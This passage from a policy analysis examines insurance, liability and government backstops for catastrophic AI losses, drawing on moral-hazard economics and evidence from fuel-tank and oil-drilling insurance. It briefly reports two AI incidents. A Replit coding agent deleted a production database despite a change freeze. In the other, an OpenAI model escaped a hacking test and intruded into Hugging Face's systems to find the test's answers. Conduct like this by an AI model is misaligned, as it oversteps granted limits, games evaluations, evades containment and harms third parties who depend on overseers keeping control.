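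The paper leaves open who would be insured. Allen writes that an AI version would need a new way to divide the retention between developers and the businesses that use their models, but does not propose one. If Congress backed only developers' liability insurance, a warehouse company whose insurer had excluded AI would still have no policy of its own that paid when an AI model it used failed.

CSIS gives figures for the layered version, about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and attributes them to the July report. In that report's discussion of backstops, $500 million is the size of the nuclear first layer, and the report calls the proportions of its own AI tower illustrative. The figures usefully indicate scale, but nobody has derived them from estimates of AI losses.

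Both versions would need a clear definition of the catastrophe. Allen recommends that Congress specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies them. A dispute between the pharmaceutical company Merck and its insurers shows the danger of a vague definition. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, they fought over whether a war exclusion removed about $1.4 billion of cover, and did not settle until January 2024.

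Allen also proposes that Congress prepare the backstop but wait to introduce it until there is better data on AI incidents. Waiting may be realistic. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares several ways to share AI losses and rates a TRIA-style backstop highest for capacity but lowest for near-term political prospects, because no AI catastrophe has yet forced a government to act. A pool of insurers has a different problem, because it is hard to define who belongs in a pool of businesses that use AI.

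| Scheme | Who is insured | Layers | Compulsory? | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson (in force) | Reactor operators | Private insurance, then industry contributions, up to a limit on liability | Yes | For large commercial reactors, Congress reviews losses above the limit |
| Trout, nuclear precedent | Frontier developers | Insurance for liability up to a cap | Yes | Handles uninsurable risks separately |
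| Trout, indemnification | Developers above a computing threshold | Government indemnity | Yes | Charges a fee and pays directly |
| Trout, narrow mandate | A few frontier developers | A mutual or an insurers' pool | Yes | Requires the cover and can force insurers to pool |
| Stetler | Frontier developers | Private insurance, a pool for recurring losses, federal reinsurance | Yes | Reinsures extreme losses |
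| Lawfare | Frontier developers, in effect | The responsible developer, then all the others | Yes | Makes the others contribute |
| Henson | AI companies | Each company's policy, then a shared fund | Yes | Backs a scheme modelled on Price-Anderson |
| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers, for catastrophes | Private insurance, a mutual, catastrophe bonds, government | Undecided | Absorbs losses above the private layers |
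| CSIS, TRIA-style version | Probably deployers, through their insurers | Insurance industry's retention, then federal reinsurance | Undecided | Reinsures certified catastrophes |
| CSIS, Price-Anderson-style version | Probably developers | Private cover, an industry pool, government | Undecided | Sits above the industry's money |

### The deployer as victim and injurer

A deployer can be liable for someone else's loss or suffer a loss itself, as two small incidents show. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour for a customer, a third-party loss that cost it about 800 Canadian dollars. In another case that Trout and colleagues describe, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, which was a first-party loss for the database's owner.

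When one model fails at thousands of businesses, it causes first-party and third-party losses at once. Suppose 2,000 freight companies use the same model to schedule deliveries. The developer updates it, and it begins sending refrigerated lorries to the wrong warehouses. Each company loses $1 million of its own income and owes its customers $1.5 million for spoiled food. Across all the companies, that is $2 billion of first-party losses and $3 billion of third-party claims. If the companies sought to recover these losses from the developer, the full $5 billion would be third-party claims against it.

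The companies probably couldn't recover much of their losses from the developer under their contracts. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other model developers offer comparable terms. If each freight company paid $200,000 a year, it could recover at most $200,000 of its $2.5 million loss. The developer would owe the 2,000 companies no more than $400 million, or 8% of their total losses. A freight company's insurer would generally face the same limit if it paid the company's claim and then sought the money from the developer through subrogation.

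Developers make an exception for intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against certain copyright and similar claims, but not against claims over injuries, discrimination, fraud or cyberattacks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* attributes the narrow scope of these promises to the developers' refusal to accept open-ended liability for every use a customer might make of a model.

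The food companies never agreed to the developer's terms, so they could try to sue the developer directly. But they would need a legal basis for the claim, and suing the freight company that had promised to deliver the food would often be easier.

A TRIA-style backstop for deployers could help with all $5 billion if the freight companies had bought policies covering both kinds of loss. A Price-Anderson-style backstop for developers would work well for the food companies if the law let them sue the developer without proving negligence. It might not help with the freight companies' own $2 billion unless the law also overrode the limits in their contracts. Trout's proposal for exclusive developer liability covers harm to third parties, but it does not settle whether a developer's paying customer counts as one.

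The July report also leaves a gap between its two kinds of cover. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures at the company that supplies the model, because such failures could produce thousands of claims at once. This makes sense for an insurer trying to stay solvent, but it would leave the freight companies with no first-party cover for the failure most likely to hurt all of them. The catastrophe backstop would protect the developer, and unless it also paid business customers, the freight companies would bear most of the loss.

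Even applying the exclusion could be difficult, because an insurer would have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in how a particular company had set it up. One suggested method is to rerun the same prompts on the model alone, then check the company's added training data, its instructions to the model and the documents the model had retrieved. Much of this would be impossible without logs.

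Deployers in the same sector could also form a risk retention group, a liability insurer that its members own, and buy reinsurance for larger losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* calls this plausible where members use AI in similar ways. Such a group would suit routine errors better than the freight example, where every member would claim on the same night.

### What companies can buy in 2026

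Most insurance coverage for AI accidents is still unintended. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from existing policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Insurers are now preparing to limit this coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. It confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

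More than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. Some exclusions are extremely broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved.

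Regulatory approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. The approvals are therefore better evidence of what insurers fear than of how many businesses have lost cover. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about AI being uninsurable are exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will probably develop, as it did for cyber risk.

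A small specialist market exists. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million for problems such as false outputs and poor performance, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo's policies cover lawsuits over generative AI. Munich Re agrees with the customer on an accuracy target for a model and pays if the model misses it. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policies covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that rely on a service such as ChatGPT, as many small businesses do.

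A $50 million policy would cover one freight company's $2.5 million loss, but only a twentieth of the container port's $1 billion loss. An insurer that sold such policies to all 2,000 freight companies would face $5 billion in claims from one faulty update.

The developers' own cover is also small for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive can help a company organise its reserves, but it adds no outside money for victims unless it buys reinsurance. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed the available insurance capacity.

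These amounts are far below the low tens of billions that Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb. They expect individual businesses to be able to buy cover in the billions by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on incident data, standards and catastrophe models. Until then, a law requiring developers to carry $10 billion of commercial insurance might be impossible to obey.

An incident has already raised the question of who would pay. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models. The model had escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

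The incident caused little harm, but a more destructive one could have left Hugging Face with no obvious source of compensation. Security executives who reviewed the case advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user", because a policy that counts only employees and contractors as users might not cover a rogue agent's actions. Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed by the time of the CSIS paper.

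## How each kind of cover changes the incentive to take care

Insurance affects how often accidents happen as well as who pays for them. Liability cover creates moral hazard for the developer, and first-party cover creates it for the port. Economists analyse both cases by treating safety as something a company buys until another dollar of precaution would save it less than a dollar of expected loss. The amount it buys therefore depends on how much of the loss it would bear.

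### The developer's choice

Suppose an AI developer's models could cause a catastrophe that does $100 billion of harm to other people. If the developer spends nothing on preventing it, the chance is 1% a year, and every additional $35 million of yearly safety spending halves that chance. (All figures for this developer are invented.) In millions of dollars, yearly spending of $x$ gives an accident probability of

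$$p(x)=0.01\,e^{-x/50}$$

If the developer itself would bear a loss of $L$ in the accident, its expected yearly cost is

$$x+p(x)L$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the spending that minimises this cost:

$$x=50\ln\left(\frac{0.01L}{50}\right)$$

When the developer would bear less than $5 billion of the loss, the formula gives a negative number and the developer spends nothing. The insurance arrangements below differ only in how much of the loss the developer bears.

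| Arrangement ($ million) | Loss that affects the developer's choice | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of accident | Safety spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all the harm, or pays a fee priced on its observed care | 100,000 | 150 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Assets of 20,000 and no insurance | 20,000 | 69 | 0.25% | 319 |
| Retention of 10,000 and a flat fee | 10,000 | 35 | 0.5% | 535 |
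| Retention of 500 and a flat fee | 500 | 0 | 1% | 1,000 |

The total in the last column includes the harm regardless of who pays for it, and is lowest when the developer spends $150 million on safety. A developer that could pay the whole $100 billion would choose to spend that amount on safety without being required to. So would a developer with a risk-priced premium equal to the expected harm, because every improvement in safety would lower the premium. At $150 million of safety spending, the premium would be $50 million a year, which a company can afford without having $100 billion.

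The developer with $20 billion in assets is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so it acts as if the accident would do only $20 billion of harm. In the last two rows, the developer pays the same fee however careful it is, so the fee doesn't affect its safety spending. With a $500 million retention and no precautions, accidents cost the developer an average of $5 million a year, so spending $35 million to halve that cost would not be worthwhile for it.

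A real developer would probably spend something, since an accident could also drive away customers and investors. If those uninsured losses came to $9.5 billion, the developer with the $500 million retention would spend $35 million, the same as the one with the $10 billion retention.

A government backstop weakens a developer's incentive to take care only where it removes a loss the developer would otherwise have borne. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion in harm, and the government pays only for harm above $20 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets still stands to lose everything, so it still spends $69 million on safety, and the victims receive $80 billion that it could never have paid. A developer with $100 billion in assets, however, would cut its safety spending from $150 million to $69 million, making the accident five times as likely. The threshold may therefore need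 to rise as a company grows.

In this example, raising the loss a developer bears from $200 billion to $400 billion leads it to spend another $35 million on safety, which halves the chance of an accident. Trout claims that raising a liability cap far above $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful. That is true only if, beyond some point, extra spending provides almost no protection against extreme accidents. Trout considers this likely, but it is an assumption about the technology.

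### Developers that cannot pay

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory behind this example. His paper *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) examines how liability rules and both kinds of insurance affect the incentive to prevent accidents. In theory, governments have no reason to restrict liability insurance if injurers can pay for all the harm they do and courts make them pay, even when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are.

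Insurance customers may choose to keep part of the risk. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, considers an injurer who can spend $1,000 to cut the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. If the injurer insures the full amount and the insurer can't see the precaution, the injurer has no reason to take it, and the fair premium is $10,000. If the injurer insures only $60,000, it has $40,000 of its own money at stake and takes the precaution, which lowers the premium to $4,200. The injurer may well prefer the second policy. A free government layer removes this incentive, because keeping more of the risk no longer saves any premium. Legislators then have to decide how much risk the developer should keep.

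The case for leaving liability insurance alone is weaker when injurers are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and that care rises with assets. Judgment-proof injurers may also take on activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

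Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy insurance. If the developer with $20 billion in assets insured the full $100 billion, four-fifths of its premium would cover harm beyond its assets. Safety spending and a risk-priced premium would together cost it $200 million a year. Without insurance, it spends $69 million a year on safety and loses an average of $50 million a year to accidents, a total of $119 million.

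If a government makes insurance compulsory, the effect on care depends on what insurers can observe. If they can adjust the premium to the developer's precautions, the developer spends the full $150 million on care. If they can't, and the policy covers everything, the developer spends nothing. The accident is then four times as likely as it was without insurance, although the victims receive full compensation. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce it when they can't.

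Shavell therefore concludes that if compulsory liability insurance would make injurers careless, requiring victims to buy more first-party insurance might be the best way to compensate them. The port's own insurer would pay the port, while the developer would still have its $20 billion at risk. But the developer keeps its incentive to take care only if someone tries to recover the money from it.

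Some governments have gone further and banned liability insurance. The Soviet Union did so, apparently because officials feared that insurance would weaken liability's deterrent effect. In the example, a ban would lead the $20 billion developer to spend $69 million, about twice what it would spend with a $10 billion retention and a flat fee. But $80 billion of harm would go uncompensated.

Another option is to require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they could cause. A $100 billion minimum would lead to $150 million of safety spending, but it would also shut out a smaller company that could comfortably afford the $200 million a year needed to operate safely and pay for its expected harm. The minimum would probably leave only a few very large firms in the industry.

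Economists have raised two objections to the claim that judgment-proof companies take less care. The first, which Trout discusses, is Randolph Beard's point that a judgment-proof company gets its precautions at a discount, because victims might otherwise have taken the money it spends on safety. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. For the $20 billion developer, it is about a quarter of a cent per dollar, because there is only a 0.25% chance that victims would have taken the money. Second, *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some risk-averse injurers who can't pay in full may spend more on care than some who can. This could apply to a founder with most of their wealth in one company, but less well to a company whose shareholders have spread their money across many investments.

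The example so far assumes strict liability, but the choice of liability rule also affects incentives. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the care courts require owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Suppose courts require the full $150 million of safety spending. A developer with more than about $37 billion in assets would spend the full amount to avoid liability. Under strict liability, a developer with $37 billion would spend only about $100 million, because more care reduces but does not eliminate the chance of having to pay. The $20 billion developer would still choose to be negligent, because its safety spending and expected liability would total $119 million, less than the $150 million needed to meet the standard. These results depend on courts knowing how much care is enough, which is hard to judge when the technology changes every year.

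Victims may also be unable to prove who harmed them. If a developer with $100 billion in assets has only a 50% chance of being held responsible, it spends $115 million on safety instead of $150 million. Even a perfectly risk-priced premium wouldn't correct this, because the insurer would also expect to pay only half the time.

### How much to build

Care is how safely a company carries out an activity, and it is a separate decision from how much of the activity to carry out. A driver can go more slowly or drive fewer miles, and a developer can contain its agents better or train fewer of them. A flat fee does not affect care, but it can affect the scale of the activity.

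Suppose the developer's programme earns $300 million a year before safety and accident costs. If the developer pays a premium priced to its risk for all the harm, it spends $200 million on safety and premiums together and keeps $100 million. If it has a $500 million retention and a free backstop, it takes no precautions, loses $5 million a year on average and keeps $295 million. The programme causes $1 billion of expected harm a year in this second case, and the government pays for nearly all of it.

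If the government charged the developer a flat fee equal to that expense, $995 million a year, the developer would close the programme. That would prevent the harm but also end a programme the developer could have run safely at a profit.

A fee can also depend on how much a company does. Shavell argues that insurers can usually observe the scale of an activity, such as the miles someone drives, more easily than the care taken. Trout's proposed fee for each training run could work this way, because the developer would pay for each extra run even if nobody could tell how carefully it was conducted. A fixed yearly fee for the whole company would affect only whether it stays in business.

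Direct safety rules can require a developer to contain its agents, but a developer that complies doesn't pay for the harm that may still occur, so it may train too many agents. A government that can't observe care well enough to price it could combine rules for how developers conduct training with a fee that rises with the number or size of the runs.

### The port's choice

The port has a similar decision to make about its own defences. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance each year of an attack, which it can't change. It can reduce the damage by keeping backups, separating its networks and training staff to handle containers by hand. In millions of dollars, if it spends $y$ a year on this hardening, an attack costs

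$$1{,}000\,e^{-y/0.25}$$

so about $173,000 of yearly spending halves the damage. If the port's premium reflects a share $s$ of its expected loss, the port minimises

$$y+s\,e^{-y/0.25}$$

and spends $0.25\ln(4s)$, or nothing if the share is 25% or less.

With a full-price premium, the port spends about $350,000 a year on hardening, and an attack would cost $250 million. If a government backstop reduces the premium to 40% of the expected loss, the port cuts that spending to about $120,000, and an attack would cost $625 million. The port's expected yearly loss rises from $250,000 to about $630,000, although the chance of an attack remains 0.1%.

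The subsidy costs taxpayers $375,000 a year on average, but the port gains about $229,000 from it. The remaining $146,000 is wasted because the port has stopped taking precautions that cost less than the damage they would have prevented.

Cheap cover makes both the developer and the port less careful. A careless port mostly increases its own losses, whereas a careless developer makes an accident more likely for everyone its agents could reach. A port's defences can also stop an attack, as when a firewall keeps an intruder out, but they can't stop the developer's agent from escaping.

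Trout argues that moral hazard is typically greater in liability insurance because victims with first-party cover always suffer some harm that money can't make good. A homeowner with excellent fire insurance still doesn't want to be burned. The same reasoning applies to the port. Suppose 40% of its loss is uninsurable, such as the loss of customers who never come back, and the government covers everything else for free. The port would still spend $120,000 a year on hardening, whereas it would spend nothing without the uninsurable loss.

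The argument is stronger for people than for companies, since a company such as a port cannot suffer bodily injury. Developers also suffer losses that no liability policy covers, including damage to their reputation. But most of the harm in a catastrophic AI accident would fall on outsiders, and the developer might lose only a small fraction as much. Outsiders also cannot take their business elsewhere, as customers can, which is why Trout expects liability and insurance to matter more for accidents that harm outsiders than for faulty products.

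### When one port's security affects another

The port example leaves out how hardening one port affects other targets. Terrorists may respond to visible defences by choosing another target. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, model terrorists who divide their resources among several targets and can see how well each is protected. In the model, when one target adds protection, the terrorists reduce their total effort somewhat but put more effort into attacking each other target.

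Suppose a port can pay $300,000 a year for barriers that cut its own annual chance of attack from 0.1% to 0.05% but raise a neighbour's from 0.1% to 0.14%. If an attack on either costs $1 billion, the port's expected loss falls by $500,000 a year and the neighbour's rises by $400,000. Their combined expected loss falls by only $100,000, which is less than the barriers cost. The port will still buy them if its premium falls by the full $500,000.

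A subsidy can correct this. If the government pays 60% of the premium, the barriers save the port only $200,000, so it doesn't buy them. If the government instead contributes a fixed sum for each dollar of cover, the barriers still save the port $500,000. Lakdawalla and Zanjani show that only a subsidy that rises with the premium directly reduces the reward for hardening. TRIA is closer to that kind of subsidy because the federal government covers a share of insurers' losses for free. But the same 60% subsidy also made the port neglect its backups, which protect it without sending terrorists to other targets.

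Lakdawalla and Zanjani would rather tax or regulate the harmful precautions directly, but they doubt that governments can always identify them. A company that avoids building downtown might fear terrorists or simply prefer the suburbs. Their result can also reverse when attackers can't see the protection. Car thieves don't know which cars contain a hidden tracking device, so each device can help protect every car on the street. In such cases governments may want to encourage hardening, even by taxing insurance.

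The argument for subsidy doesn't extend easily to developers' liability. A developer that contains its own agents doesn't make a rival's agents more likely to escape. Misuse is different, because a criminal blocked by one model's safeguards may turn to a model with weaker ones, but that isn't a good reason to weaken the first model's safeguards.

Courts could also encourage potential targets to take care by making them liable to people hurt in an attack. In *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*, Lakdawalla and Talley (2005) consider this approach when the terrorists are beyond the reach of the courts. They conclude that it would be hard to create the right incentives through existing tort law, and that a mutual public insurance pool for targets, along with direct compensation for victims, might work better.

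Sometimes one company's precautions protect others. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, describe two airlines that transfer luggage to each other. Each can screen the bags its own passengers check in, at a cost of 185, but not the bags arriving from the other airline. An airline that doesn't screen faces a 20% chance of a bomb in its own luggage, which would cost it 1,000. If the other airline doesn't screen either, there is also a 10% chance that a transferred bag will carry a bomb onto the first airline's plane.

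Screening its bags costs an airline 185. This saves it an expected 200 if the other airline also screens, but only 180 if the other doesn't, because a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore wants to screen only if the other does. They could remain stuck with neither screening, each facing an expected loss of 280, even though both would prefer to screen together and pay 185 each.

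Separate first-party insurers don't solve the problem because, if the other airline doesn't screen, an insurer can offer a discount of only 180 for screening that costs 185. A single insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen and give each a discount of 200. Liability could also work, since an airline that had to pay for the damage its bags did to the other would be willing to spend up to 300 on screening. But victims would have to trace the bomb, and after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it came from.

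The problem can be worse for computer networks than for luggage, because one infected machine can infect all the others. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, the benefit of protecting a single computer falls towards zero as the number of unprotected computers on its network grows. Ports that share software may face the same problem. A government backstop covering all of them would resemble the single insurer and could make basic network security a condition of cover. The right policy therefore depends on whether a precaution helps to protect other ports, as an uninfected network does, or diverts attackers to them, as a fence may.

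### Cover that attracts attackers

In *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020) examine how insurance can encourage people outside the contract to cause losses. Kidnapping, for example, becomes more profitable if insurance lets a family pay a larger ransom. They say a peace group reported that Colombian guerrillas sometimes looked up their captives on a laptop to see what they were worth and whether they had insurance. Unlike kidnappers, terrorists who destroy a port don't collect the insurance money.

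The evidence that insurance increases kidnapping is weak. Italy restricted ransom payments in 1991, and reported kidnappings fell from about 30 a year to fewer than six. But the law also froze the assets of victims' families and banned private negotiations, so insurance may have had little to do with the fall. Some families may also have stopped reporting kidnappings to the police. Colombia banned kidnap insurance in 1993 but increased penalties for kidnapping at the same time.

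Fink and Pingle (2014), in *Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes*, find that kidnap insurance can still benefit risk-averse families, as long as it doesn't increase the risk of kidnapping too much. It may also save lives, because some families can then pay a ransom they otherwise couldn't.

Insurers can reduce the risk of kidnapping by controlling ransoms. Anja Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) describes how competing insurers at Lloyd's of London keep ransoms stable by using standard contracts, following the same procedures for resolving kidnappings and sharing information. Most kidnappings end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*. An insurer that overpays makes kidnapping more attractive and raises costs for the others, so Lloyd's can exclude insurers that break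 the rules.

Insurers have been less disciplined about ransomware, in which hackers lock a company's data and demand payment. King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* reports that insurers paid the first, fairly small demands without question to get their customers back in business. A backstop that reimbursed ports for ransoms could therefore invite more attacks. One that covered only repairs and lost income would not pay hackers directly and might make ports more willing to refuse their demands.

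Liability cover can attract claimants in a similar way. Siegelman and Parchomovsky note that people who sue over injuries in the United States typically claim no more than the defendant's insurance covers. A government promise to cover billions of dollars of each developer's liability could encourage larger lawsuits, including some with little merit.

A backstop can also make a developer's lenders less watchful. Siegelman and Parchomovsky describe a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when creditors expected the government to rescue the largest banks and so saw little need to monitor the risks those banks took. A lender that could lose its money in an AI catastrophe has a reason to ask how the developer contains its agents, but it has much less reason to ask if the government has promised to pay the damages.

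## What the evidence shows about insured victims and insured risk creators

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can measure how a backstop would change the behaviour of AI developers. But American states have insured other risk creators against fuel tank leaks for a flat fee. What happened after Michigan stopped doing this supports the prediction that AI developers would take less care if their payments did not depend on how careful they were. There is less evidence about victims. The claim that TRIA created moral hazard rests on one study of how insurers spread their risks, which is weak evidence about whether the businesses they covered became careless.

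### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Steel tanks buried under petrol stations rust, and the fuel can leak into drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring owners to carry at least $1 million of cover per leak for cleaning up the site and compensating neighbours. Many stations were small businesses, and a bad leak could easily cost more than all their future profits. Private insurance was scarce and expensive. After owners protested, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that counted as cover under the federal rules.

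An owner typically paid such a fund $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new or 30 years old, and drivers paid most of the cost through a fuel tax. The owner therefore had little reason to do more than the law required.

By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan's fund needed another $234 million, but the public opposed higher fuel taxes, so legislators closed the fund to new claims. From July 1995, every tank owner in Michigan needed private insurance.

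Private insurers based their premiums on risk. In 2004, the insurer Zurich charged a basic premium of $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more than a single-walled one, but it saved the owner about $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting later savings. Some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks.

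*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the leaks reported in the three states before and after Michigan's change, using data on about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
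| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became less common everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until 1998 to upgrade or close their old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's initial rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

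That figure assumes that without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its rate had further to fall. If it had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. On that assumption, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, still more than a quarter of those that would otherwise have happened.

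### Why the tank study is unusually good, and where it is weak

In most research on whether insurance makes people less careful, it is hard to separate moral hazard from selection. Wheelock and Wilson, whose 1995 study Yin and colleagues discuss, found that Kansas banks in a state deposit insurance scheme were more likely to fail than banks outside it. Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers, so they have less reason to check whether the bank is safe. But the riskiest banks may have been the keenest to join, so the scheme may have attracted reckless banks without making any bank more reckless.

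The evidence from fuel tanks largely avoids the problem of careful and careless owners choosing different kinds of insurance. The public funds were so cheap that practically every owner used them, and when Michigan closed its fund, every owner had to leave it.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout the period. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 sites, while the rate in Illinois fell from 6.27 to 3.72. The number of tanks at these Michigan sites also fell by 16%, while the number in Illinois barely changed. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save an owner about $3,300 in premiums, against roughly $2,700 in extra financing costs. Under the public fund, the owner would have had the same financing costs but no premium savings.

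The other half came from sites that eventually closed. The sites that closed in Michigan had been leakier than those that closed in Illinois, though the share that closed was no larger. Private insurance for a typical site cost $1,000 to $3,000 more per year, too little to ruin a profitable station but perhaps enough to close a marginal one with bad tanks. Risk-priced premiums therefore seem to have affected both how carefully owners stored fuel and which sites stayed open.

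The main weakness is that only one state switched. Something else specific to Michigan after 1995 could have reduced leaks there. The study's narrow margins of error don't account for that possibility, because they mostly allow for mistakes in recording leaks. The records also lack installation dates for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana. These gaps make the analysis of which sites were still operating less reliable, though they don't affect the count of leaks.

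Owners in Michigan might also have started hiding leaks, since Zurich raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely because the fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers normally tested the soil before purchasing a site. Nine more states closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007, and the researchers asked others to repeat the study there.

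The public funds could have demanded more care without varying their fees, because they officially required owners to meet federal technical standards and could have refused to pay those who didn't. William Foskett, an EPA official, told the researchers that states often did not use this power. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left polluted sites uncleaned. Foskett wrote that paying for cleanups was "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". A government that promised to pay for AI accidents would face the same difficulty, because refusing to pay when a developer had broken the safety rules would mostly punish the victims.

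Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, also examined fuel tanks. They found that fines after a leak did too little to encourage care because small firms could escape them through bankruptcy. Firms also ignored rules on how to manage the risk. Insurance could produce the right level of care even where fines and rules had failed.

### Texas oil producers

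Michigan withdrew public cover from risk creators, whereas a 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to buy cover that many had done without. The insurance had to cover environmental damage beyond what the producers' own assets could pay for. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based each producer's premium on its ability to pay for damage and its safety record.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas administrative records to study how producers responded to the law. As expected, it affected small firms most, because they had been the most likely to escape their debts through bankruptcy. Their environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less oil and gas. Larger firms with better records took over most of that production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks this production may have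 cost society more than it was worth.

This is good evidence that judgment-proof firms take too many risks. It is less informative about how much insurers achieved by supervising their customers, because the law changed the size of small firms' operations as well as their conduct. A small producer with a bad record could become safer, shrink or leave the industry, any of which would reduce pollution in Texas. Large and small producers may also have differed in other ways, such as the age of their wells.

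In Texas, more liability insurance was associated with less pollution, while in Michigan a public fund that covered liability was associated with more leaks. Risk-based pricing could explain the difference. In Texas a bad safety record raised the premium, but Michigan's fund charged owners nothing extra for risky tanks.

Private insurance does not always have this effect. Chen and colleagues (2022) found moral hazard in environmental liability insurance. Trout notes that critics have documented some insurers underpricing risks to win customers and others encouraging customers to hide information or tick boxes to avoid liability.

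Cyber insurance is a closer comparison to AI insurance than fuel tank insurance is, and its record is mixed. In the CSIS paper, Allen credits insurers with largely determining corporate cybersecurity practice, because customers had to meet their conditions. But he also writes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them. An insurer can learn a fuel tank's age and material from a form, but it can learn far less about a computer network that way, and an AI developer's containment measures would probably be even harder to assess.

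### Where the claim about TRIA comes from

Allen's claim that TRIA has generated moral hazard comes from a footnote in the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. The footnote cites one study, *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011), which is about insurers. The study did not find that businesses neglected their security because they had terrorism cover.

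Michel-Kerjan and Raschky found that American insurers had spread their terrorism risk much less widely than their ordinary property risk, which has no federal backstop. They called this "tentative evidence" of moral hazard, arguing that insurers with free federal reinsurance have less reason to avoid concentrated losses.

A related working paper, *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010), uses data from the insurance broker Marsh on 1,808 large American companies in 2007. About 59% had terrorism cover. The paper identifies the insurer for 421 of these companies, which had only 15 insurers between them.

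An insurer that worries about concentration should charge more per dollar of coverage to a customer who makes up a large share of its business, because one loss at that customer could seriously damage the insurer. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues measured this share by dividing the maximum payout under a customer's policy by the insurer's total premiums. They found that the price rose with the share for property insurance, but found no significant relationship for terrorism insurance.

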